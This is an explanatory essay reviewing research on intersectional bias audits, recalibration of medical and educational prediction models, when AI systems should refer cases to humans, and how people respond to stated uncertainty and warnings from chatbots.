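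In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) argue that many audits of language models use the wrong baseline. These audits report an intersectional effect if a model treats people with a combination of traits worse than people with any one of those traits alone. In the paper's example, a model rates the mental health of imaginary people. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman gets both increases, and her distance from the Hindu man is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Because 5 is greater than both 3 and 4, the usual test reports an intersectional effect, even though the traits don't interact.

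The usual test can also miss a real interaction. Suppose the model adds 3 points of anxiety for a woman and subtracts 4 for a Muslim, so the additive prediction for a Muslim woman is −1. If the model gives her −3, the interaction is 2 points. But the test doesn't flag her, because −3 is closer to the reference than the −4 for a Muslim.

Rahul and colleagues' alternative, the Additive Intersectional Screen, measures how far a combination's average rating is from its additive prediction. That distance is 0 in the first example and 2 in the second. To see how large the distance could be by chance, the researchers build 2,000 artificial datasets that keep each trait's separate effect. In each one, they randomly reverse the sign of the leftover part of every person's rating, which cancels out any interaction. They then adjust the distances for group size and record the largest in each dataset.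 They flag a real combination only if its distance exceeds 95% of these maximums.

Both tests were checked on synthetic data with 738 pairs of traits. The first column of results comes from datasets with no interactions, so every flag in it is a false positive. The second column comes from datasets with planted interactions of known size.

| Test | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
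|---|---|---|
| Worse than each trait alone, usual chance baseline | 66.1 | 48% |
| Worse than each trait alone, corrected chance baseline | 0.03 | 32% |
| Additive Intersectional Screen | 0.09 | 84% |

The usual baseline shuffles identities among people, which removes each trait's separate effect as well as the interactions between traits. Almost any trait with a separate effect then looks surprising. The corrected baseline keeps the separate effects, which nearly eliminates false flags, but the test then misses most real interactions.

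The new test is less reliable when answers are whole numbers, as they are on most questionnaires, because rounding can create small departures from the additive prediction. With rounded answers, the test gave at least one false flag in 20% of datasets without planted interactions. MAIHDA, a multilevel regression that gives every subgroup its own adjustment and is standard in social epidemiology, did so in 97%. In datasets with planted interactions, 72% of the new test's flags were correct, compared with 28% of MAIHDA's.

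Rahul and colleagues then had 13 open language models rate 10,000 invented people in India on 82 questionnaire items. The new test flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs per model (3.0%), and the usual test flagged 52 (7.1%). Both tests flagged only about nine of the same pairs per model. Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation accounted for a third of the new test's flags. The effects on individual scales were small. For example, a typical model rated a queer transgender person 0.28 points less anxious on a 21-point scale than the separate effects of the two labels predicted.

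These results suggest that the combined effect of two identity labels is usually close to the sum of their separate effects. They are weaker evidence about the pregnant patient with diabetes and atrial fibrillation, because the study tested only pairs of labels and examined ratings that have no right answer. Only about half of the flagged pairs reappeared in a new sample of invented people.

Results for one pair of traits may not apply to another. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six models on questions about people described by race and gender, or by race and economic status. When a question contained enough information, the models were more accurate if the right answer fitted a stereotype about race and economic status. For race and gender, five of the six were more accurate if the right answer contradicted a stereotype.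 When the information was insufficient, the models mostly gave the correct answer, "unknown". That left few definite answers to compare between groups, so a model that abstains appropriately can be harder to audit.

### Recalibrating medical risk scores

If an audit finds that predictions for a group are too high or too low, a hospital can adjust them. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (2021), Barda, Yona and colleagues adapted an algorithm to do this for many overlapping groups at once. They applied it to the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke, and FRAX, which estimates the risk of a broken bone.

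*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* reports that Barda and colleagues had data on more than a million people from one Israeli health organisation for each score. They defined groups by age, sex, ethnicity, economic status and immigration history, and required at least 5,000 people in each. They fitted the corrections on 70% of the records and tested them on the rest.

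If the invented hospital used the same minimum, its 4,000 pregnant patients would be too few to count as a group. It would need about 167 million records to include patients with the combination of pregnancy, diabetes and atrial fibrillation, which three patients in 100,000 have. The method suits broad groups whose predicted risks are consistently wrong, and it needs a very large health system even for those.

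Corrections also have to work on future patients, who may differ from past ones. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) adjusted predictions for groups defined by combinations of traits such as age, gender and economic status. They tested the models on populations that differed in place and time, or because of migration. They measured error mainly as the gap between a group's average prediction and the share of its members who had the outcome. The adjustments reduced the mean error by 71.8%, averaged over the two experiments. This is good evidence that the corrections can still work when the population changes, although a correct average for a group doesn't guarantee good predictions for smaller groups within it.

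Results from Singapore were more mixed. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* reports that recalibrating the Pooled Cohort Equations improved predictions across combinations of sex and ethnicity in one group of participants. In a second group, the recalibrated equations did better than the originals but still misestimated risk for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women. These populations are large, so even plentiful data doesn't guarantee that a correction will work everywhere.

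#### How small the groups can be

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tried to include much smaller groups. Their models predicted whether patients in two Boston emergency departments would be admitted to hospital. The researchers compared separate corrections for race, ethnicity and gender with corrections for combinations of these traits. The table gives the average calibration error across the combined groups, in percentage points.

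| Emergency department | Visits | No correction | Separate traits | Combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly adults | 160,016 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Children's hospital | 22,222 | 11.1 | 8.6 | 8.0 |

Correcting for combined groups helped in both places, and the models ranked patients by risk about as well as before. The average result supports using combined groups when there is enough data, but the results for the smallest groups are much less certain.

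American Indian and Alaska Native men made about 0.1% of the visits to the first department, or roughly 160, and half of each dataset was used for testing. Correcting for combined groups instead of separate traits lowered the calibration error for these men from 11.9 points (95% interval 6.0 to 16.3) to 9.7 points (3.3 to 15.9). If 80 test visits were divided evenly among ten bins, each bin would contain eight. Even perfectly calibrated predictions of between 10% and 30% would then appear to be wrong by about 9 to 13 points on average. Much of the measured error for these men may therefore be noise.

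An even smaller group at the children's hospital, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, made only 28 visits, 11 of which ended in admission. Among the non-Hispanic boys in this group, a different correction lowered the share of admissions that the model missed from 13.4% to 10.3%. These boys had at most 11 admissions, so a drop of about 3 points is less than one patient.

Lett and colleagues report that both improvements were statistically significant. They repeated the experiment with 100 random divisions of the same records, so the results didn't depend on one lucky split. But the repetitions added no new patients, so they can't show that the improvement would occur in a new group of boys. The study also set a minimum group size of 0.1% of the sample, more than 30 times the share of patients with the pregnant patient's three conditions.

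#### Why a group's predictions are wrong

Correcting a model's predictions can make them accurate on past records and still be a mistake. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjust predictions without asking why they were wrong. It describes the Framingham heart disease model, whose developers used data from a mostly white population. A later study found that the model overestimated the risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. The study's researchers recalibrated the model but didn't discuss what had caused the errors in those groups.

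Lowering the predictions makes them more accurate if the group really has fewer heart attacks. If its members have as many heart attacks as others but the records miss more of them, lowering the predictions would make the model underestimate their risk. An audit that used the same records would show excellent calibration in both cases.

### Early warnings for college students

Colleges use early-warning systems to predict which students may drop out, so that advisers can offer help. Companies supply many of these systems, and a college usually sees each student's score but can't change the model behind it. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined what a college can still do. They used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario and tested six ways of adjusting a model's scores or decisions to make them fairer.

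The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the differences between groups. Two of them favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. The researchers use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where a dashboard shows fairer numbers while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse.

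McConvey and colleagues illustrate the problem with two composite students. One is a 19-year-old woman, the first in her family to attend college. The system flags her largely because of her background, although she is doing well. The other is an international student in his first semester who is struggling with coursework in his third language. International students have usually completed their courses, so the model predicts that he will too, and no adviser contacts him. A good record among students who share one common trait can therefore hide a need for help that comes from a combination of traits.

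These errors can occur even if the scores are perfectly calibrated in each group. At a hypothetical college, a model gives every student either a 90% or a 50% chance of completing the course, and the college flags everyone with a 50% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who complete the course | 80% | 60% |
| Students with a score of 90% | 75% | 25% |
| Students with a score of 50%, all flagged | 25% | 75% |
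| Share of successful students flagged | 16% | 63% |
| Share of dropouts not flagged | 38% | 6% |

In both groups, 90% of students with the higher score and half of those with the lower score complete the course. The scores would therefore pass a calibration audit, even though the college misses more than a third of the dropouts in group A and flags most of the successful students in group B. Equalising these error rates would require flagging or scoring students with the same chance of success differently. More generally, when groups succeed at different rates, no method can give them the same calibration, error rates and share of flags all at once.

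Auditors therefore have to decide which error matters most. If help is welcome and the college has enough advisers, missing a struggling student is usually worse than contacting one who doesn't need help. If a flag carries a stigma or advisers are scarce, unnecessary flags also do harm. McConvey and colleagues add that students who are likely to drop out don't always need help, and that evidence that these systems reduce dropout is limited.

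School audits seldom report how uncertain their comparisons are. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) makes this criticism of studies that compare groups under policies based on predictions. It estimates how much gaps by gender and disability would change under each simulated policy. It also gives a range for each estimate using the bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many random samples of the original records. Without that range, a college could mistake a chance change among a few disabled students for an effect of its policy.

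Measuring gender and disability gaps separately also doesn't show how a model treats disabled women as a group. Even a college as large as the one in Ontario may have too few students with a particular combination of traits to test the model on them. If one student in 1,000 had the combination, the college would have about 170 such records, and it might need many of those to train the model.

But knowing a student's traits doesn't always improve predictions. McConvey and colleagues cite a study of public schools in Wisconsin in which models based on students' communities did as well as models based on individual students. Adding more traits to an early-warning system could therefore divide students into smaller groups without improving the warnings.

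### Essays sent to a human marker

An automated essay-scoring program can use selective prediction by marking essays when it is confident and referring the others to a human marker. To protect small groups of pupils, an audit would need to measure how many essays the program refers in each group and how often it marks the rest wrongly. Jones and colleagues' work on classifiers shows that referring uncertain cases can leave a group with mostly confident mistakes.

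Suppose an exam board uses a program to grade 20,000 essays. The program refers 20% of them to human graders and gives the wrong grade to 5% of the 16,000 it keeps. Twenty of the pupils are deaf and still learning English. Their sentence patterns are rare in the program's training data, but it assigns high confidence to its grades for 18 of their essays, and nine of those grades are wrong. It therefore refers only 10% of this group's essays and misgrades half of the rest. The nine mistakes are about 1% of the program's 800 errors, so an audit of all pupils wouldn't reveal them.

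Unlike in medicine and dropout prediction, the board doesn't have to wait for an outcome to check essay scores. It could ask two experienced markers to grade all 20 essays, including those the program was sure about. If the true error rate for such pupils were 15% instead of the usual 5%, the board would need about 80 of their essays to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It could collect these over several years or from several exam boards. Human markers can also misjudge an unfamiliar style, so their agreement with the program doesn't prove that a grade is fair.

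### Groups too small to measure

Before a hospital starts using a model, it can test the model on its 4,000 pregnant patients or its 8,000 patients with diabetes, and may find errors that it would otherwise discover only after patients had been harmed. It can't do the same for patients who are pregnant and have both diseases, because it has only three. To show that the model's error rate for such patients is below 10%, the hospital would need 29 of them and a correct answer for every one. Finding 29 would take nearly a million records.

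For language models, auditors can write the missing cases themselves. Rahul and colleagues' main test required at least 50 invented people for each pair of traits, so it left out 47 combinations of caste and economic status. To examine one such combination, they wrote four versions of each person, with neither label changed, only one changed, only the other changed, or both. They then calculated

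interaction = both changed − first only − second only + neither

Low caste and poverty interacted more strongly than a comparison pair of traits in 12 of the 13 open models, although the main test could not detect the interaction.

A hospital could use the same approach for the pregnant patient by comparing a model's advice and confidence across hundreds of invented descriptions with and without each condition. It wouldn't need any matching patients for this. But if the advice changed, the hospital would still need specialists' judgment or evidence from real patients to find out whether the new advice was right, and it has records of only three matching patients.

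## What a warning should say and how people respond

Suppose a hospital's model correctly detects that it has little evidence about patients who are pregnant and have both diabetes and atrial fibrillation. Its developers still have to decide what message to give such a patient and when to refer her to a doctor instead.

### Three replies to one patient

In atrial fibrillation, blood clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain, causing a stroke. Suppose the patient asks a chatbot whether she needs a blood thinner. These invented replies show three ways it could answer:

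| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Generic advice | "Atrial fibrillation and diabetes both raise the risk of stroke, so doctors often prescribe a blood-thinning tablet such as apixaban. Take it at the same times every day." |
| Blanket disclaimer | The same advice, followed by "I am an AI and can make mistakes. Please consult a doctor." |
| Specific warning | "Please call your maternity team today, before you start or stop any blood thinner. Atrial fibrillation and diabetes both raise the risk of stroke, and pregnancy makes blood clot more easily. Doctors usually avoid tablets such as apixaban in pregnancy and use heparin injections instead. The usual stroke score comes mostly from older people who weren't pregnant, so it may underestimate your risk, and I can't tell you by how much. A cardiologist and an obstetrician can weigh that risk against the risk of bleeding at the birth." |

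The generic advice doesn't account for her pregnancy and could put the baby at risk. The disclaimer applies equally to every answer the chatbot gives, so she can't tell from it that this one is less reliable than most. The specific warning covers what doctors know about each condition, what is unknown about all three together, which way her risk may differ from the usual estimate, and who can decide.

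According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, doctors can collect more data or consult an expert when a model lacks evidence, but can only manage the risk when the outcome is a matter of chance. A warning should therefore make clear which kind of uncertainty it concerns.

Naming a responsible professional may also make a warning less alarming. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* reports that, in a randomised trial, patients who had a structured conversation about AI-related information felt less uncertain about it afterwards than patients who received general support. Members of the public who advised the researchers thought that unexplained uncertainty could cause anxiety, and that linking it to a professional's responsibility helped. These results don't show whether patients made better decisions.

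A teacher needs the same kind of information. Suppose a deaf pupil who has just started learning English gets a low reading score. Generic advice for English learners might be to wait a year, and a blanket disclaimer would add that scores can be wrong. A specific warning would explain that a new language and hearing loss can each slow reading, and that the program has too few records of pupils with both to interpret the score. It would add that waiting may do more harm than usual, because the pupil can't pick up much English by listening. It would recommend an assessment by a teacher of the deaf, in the language the pupil knows best.

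### When to refer a case

A simple rule for referrals is named after C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. It recommends referring a case if

chance of error × cost of error > cost of referral

If an error carries a loss of 100 and a referral a loss of 5, the model should refer whenever its confidence is below 95%. An answer given with 97% confidence has an expected loss of 3, which is less than the 5 for a referral. The drug with an 89.5% probability of being safe in an untested combination has an expected loss of 10.5, so the model should refer the patient.

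This version of the rule assumes that the doctor is always right about referred cases. If the doctor would be wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss from a referral is 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15, and the threshold falls to 85%. A model that is better than the available doctor should therefore refer fewer patients.

Under the rule, rarity matters only if it raises the chance of error. Suppose that 1,000 patients have rare combinations of traits, and that the traits interact in 20 of them. The usual advice is wrong for 60% of those 20 and for 2% of the other 980. If the only information available is that a patient's combination is rare, the chance of error is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 60% = 3.2%, so the model should answer.

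Now suppose a pharmacologist can see a plausible way for the traits to interact in 40 of the patients, for example because one liver enzyme clears two of their drugs. The traits actually interact in 10 of the 40. The chance of error for each of the 40 is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 60% = 16.5%, so the model should refer them. The table compares three policies, assuming doctors get all referred cases right.

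| Policy | Patients referred | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 31.6 | 3,160 |
| Refer every rare combination | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Refer if an interaction is also plausible | 40 | 25 | 2,700 |

The last policy is the cheapest, but it misses the 10 interactions that nobody foresaw. If an error cost 200 instead of 100, referring everyone would be cheaper. Rarity still matters, because with thousands of matching patients the records would show whether the traits interact, and nobody would have to guess from pharmacology.

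The model has other options besides answering and referring. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) treats asking for more information as a separate choice, which suits patients with incomplete records. The system in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) can refer a case to a doctor with or without the AI's advice, because that advice doesn't always help. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) explains that some systems learn from examples when to refer, instead of using a confidence threshold, but three past patients would give such a system very little to learn from.

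#### Warning fatigue and unequal service

Doctors may stop reading warnings that are usually unnecessary. If the model in the example warned about every rare combination, only one warning in 50 would concern a real interaction, compared with one in four if the interaction also had to be plausible. Warnings based on rarity alone could flag up to a third of Medicare patients.

Long warnings are also a problem. Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted alerts to show how certain a prediction was, but some also wanted very little text. For doctors, the specific warning could be a single line, such as "Pregnant: usual stroke score may be too low", with the details a click away. The interviews did not measure how often clinicians ignored alerts.

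Referrals can also mean worse service for people with unusual lives. If the specialist has a three-month waiting list, an unusual patient waits months for an answer, while a typical patient gets one from the chatbot today. The chatbot can reduce this harm by giving provisional advice on whatever is well established, as in the specific warning.

A hospital could also include the delay in the penalty it assigns to a referral, but then people with the worst access to specialists would receive the riskiest answers. If travel and waiting raise the penalty from 5 to 20, for example, the threshold drops to 80%, and a patient with a 16.5% chance of a wrong answer no longer gets a referral. It would be better to make referrals easier, for instance by letting a family doctor phone the specialist. The hospital should also compare waiting times and errors between groups, since abstention helps some groups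 much less than others.

### How stated uncertainty affects people's answers

The most encouraging result on wording comes from a 2023 experiment in which Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024). Most participants saw an AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. In two of the groups, the researchers randomly chose half the answers to begin with a hedge.

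| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedge improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Because the hedges were random, they couldn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They seem to have made people more sceptical in general, since participants in the first-person group did almost as well on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). Scepticism helped because the AI was wrong half the time, but it could lower accuracy with a model that is right 95% of the time. The first-person hedge also made people less willing to use the system.

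Companies may hedge to protect themselves rather than their users. A company that gets blamed for wrong answers but not for unnecessary referrals might assign an error a penalty of 1,000 instead of 100, which raises the threshold in Chow's rule to 99.5%. Auditors could detect this by checking whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. If they aren't, the hedges give users no useful information.

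*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that used uncertainty estimates from a real model, GPT-4o-mini. The 192 participants answered medical questions similar to those in the earlier study. They saw no uncertainty estimate, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on uncertain words. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without them and between 62% and 65% with them. Shading words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scoring each reasoning step made people click links less often, on 32% of questions instead of 56%.

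People may therefore treat a detailed account of uncertainty as a substitute for checking the answer. The specific warning could have the same effect, which is one reason to begin it with an instruction to call the maternity team. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays did not improve accuracy partly because models' uncertainty estimates are often too low.

#### Whether people can judge a model's confidence

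Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. The models' internal probabilities were higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the estimate was higher for the right answer only about 59% to 60% of the time. Longer explanations made people trust the answers more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is another risk for the specific warning, because it is the longest of the three replies.

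People's estimates became more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence, for example when an uncertain answer began with "I am not sure". But on multiple-choice questions, their own answers didn't improve. Across those experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning can therefore make someone doubt an answer without helping them find a better one, so it should direct them to a person who knows more.

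People may not notice when a warning is worded mildly. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people rated 15 chatbot replies about common symptoms on a seven-point scale of how confident the chatbot sounded. Replies written to sound tentative averaged 5.0, and those written to sound confident averaged 4.9. Some of the tentative replies used phrases such as "It's probably just eye strain", which expresses much less doubt than "I am not sure".

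Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. The share of participants who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across replies with a disclaimer, and from 41% to almost 90% across replies without one. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings tailored to the symptom. Their study only weakly supports this, because it didn't compare such warnings with generic ones, and the replies also differed in accuracy and topic.

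An experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining an AI's uncertainty didn't change how confident people were in their decisions. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, a study of 308 people, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources made them rely less on wrong ones. The specific warning would probably be safer if it linked to official guidance on blood thinners in pregnancy.

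People can also learn to correct for misleading AI confidence after repeated trials, as Li and Steyvers (2026) found in *Learning to Trust*. But a doctor who sees one patient with a particular combination of traits in a career gets no such practice. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied more on an AI for cases unlike its training data, even though it performed worse on them.

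### When a model abstains in front of a clinician

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI does say so. They gave 259 hospital clinicians descriptions of real patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI made a separate prediction for each condition.

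Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the decisions affected by these replacements.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
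|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Message that the AI was abstaining | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Having the AI abstain removed the increase in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took an abstention as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or focused on the conditions the AI did make predictions for. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and by only 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced group also differed in age, sex and training.

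Participants always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the difference from that baseline. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem, and it showed that abstaining made almost no difference to missed treatments. The abstaining in this study was also nearly perfect, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction. A real model would still show some wrong predictions that it was confident in.

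Similarly, if a model gave advice about the pregnant patient's diabetes but abstained about her heart, her doctor might pay less attention to her heart. A warning that her risk of stroke may be higher than usual would be harder to mistake for reassurance than a message that only leaves the decision to the doctor, but the study didn't test such warnings.

### Good and bad advice in the same conversation

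Patients who use a chatbot at home have no clinician to correct its mistakes. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants were given medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked to respond as if they were the patient, naming possible conditions and choosing what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

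When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. These people were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a relevant condition.

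Part of the problem was that people left out important details, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, and users often failed to include it in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions that users finally listed were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly better than a random choice from the models' suggestions.

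A correct warning could get lost among other suggestions in the same way, which is a reason to put it at the start of a reply and leave out generic advice that contradicts it. If the chatbot told the pregnant patient to take apixaban and later mentioned that pregnancy might change this, she would have to work out for herself which part to follow.

Bean and colleagues also looked for signs of defensive advice, since developers may have an incentive to send too many people to a doctor. They found no significant evidence that chatbot users judged their scenarios to be more urgent than the control group did.

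The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that the company had phased out the model in the study and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. Newer models probably make fewer bad suggestions and may ask better questions, but the trial can't show how much this would help users. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, 60.7% of these simulated users identified a relevant condition, far more than the real users did. Developers therefore need to test warnings on real people as well as simulated ones. The scenarios also involved common conditions, and Bean and colleagues note that the results might differ for rare conditions or less typical symptoms.
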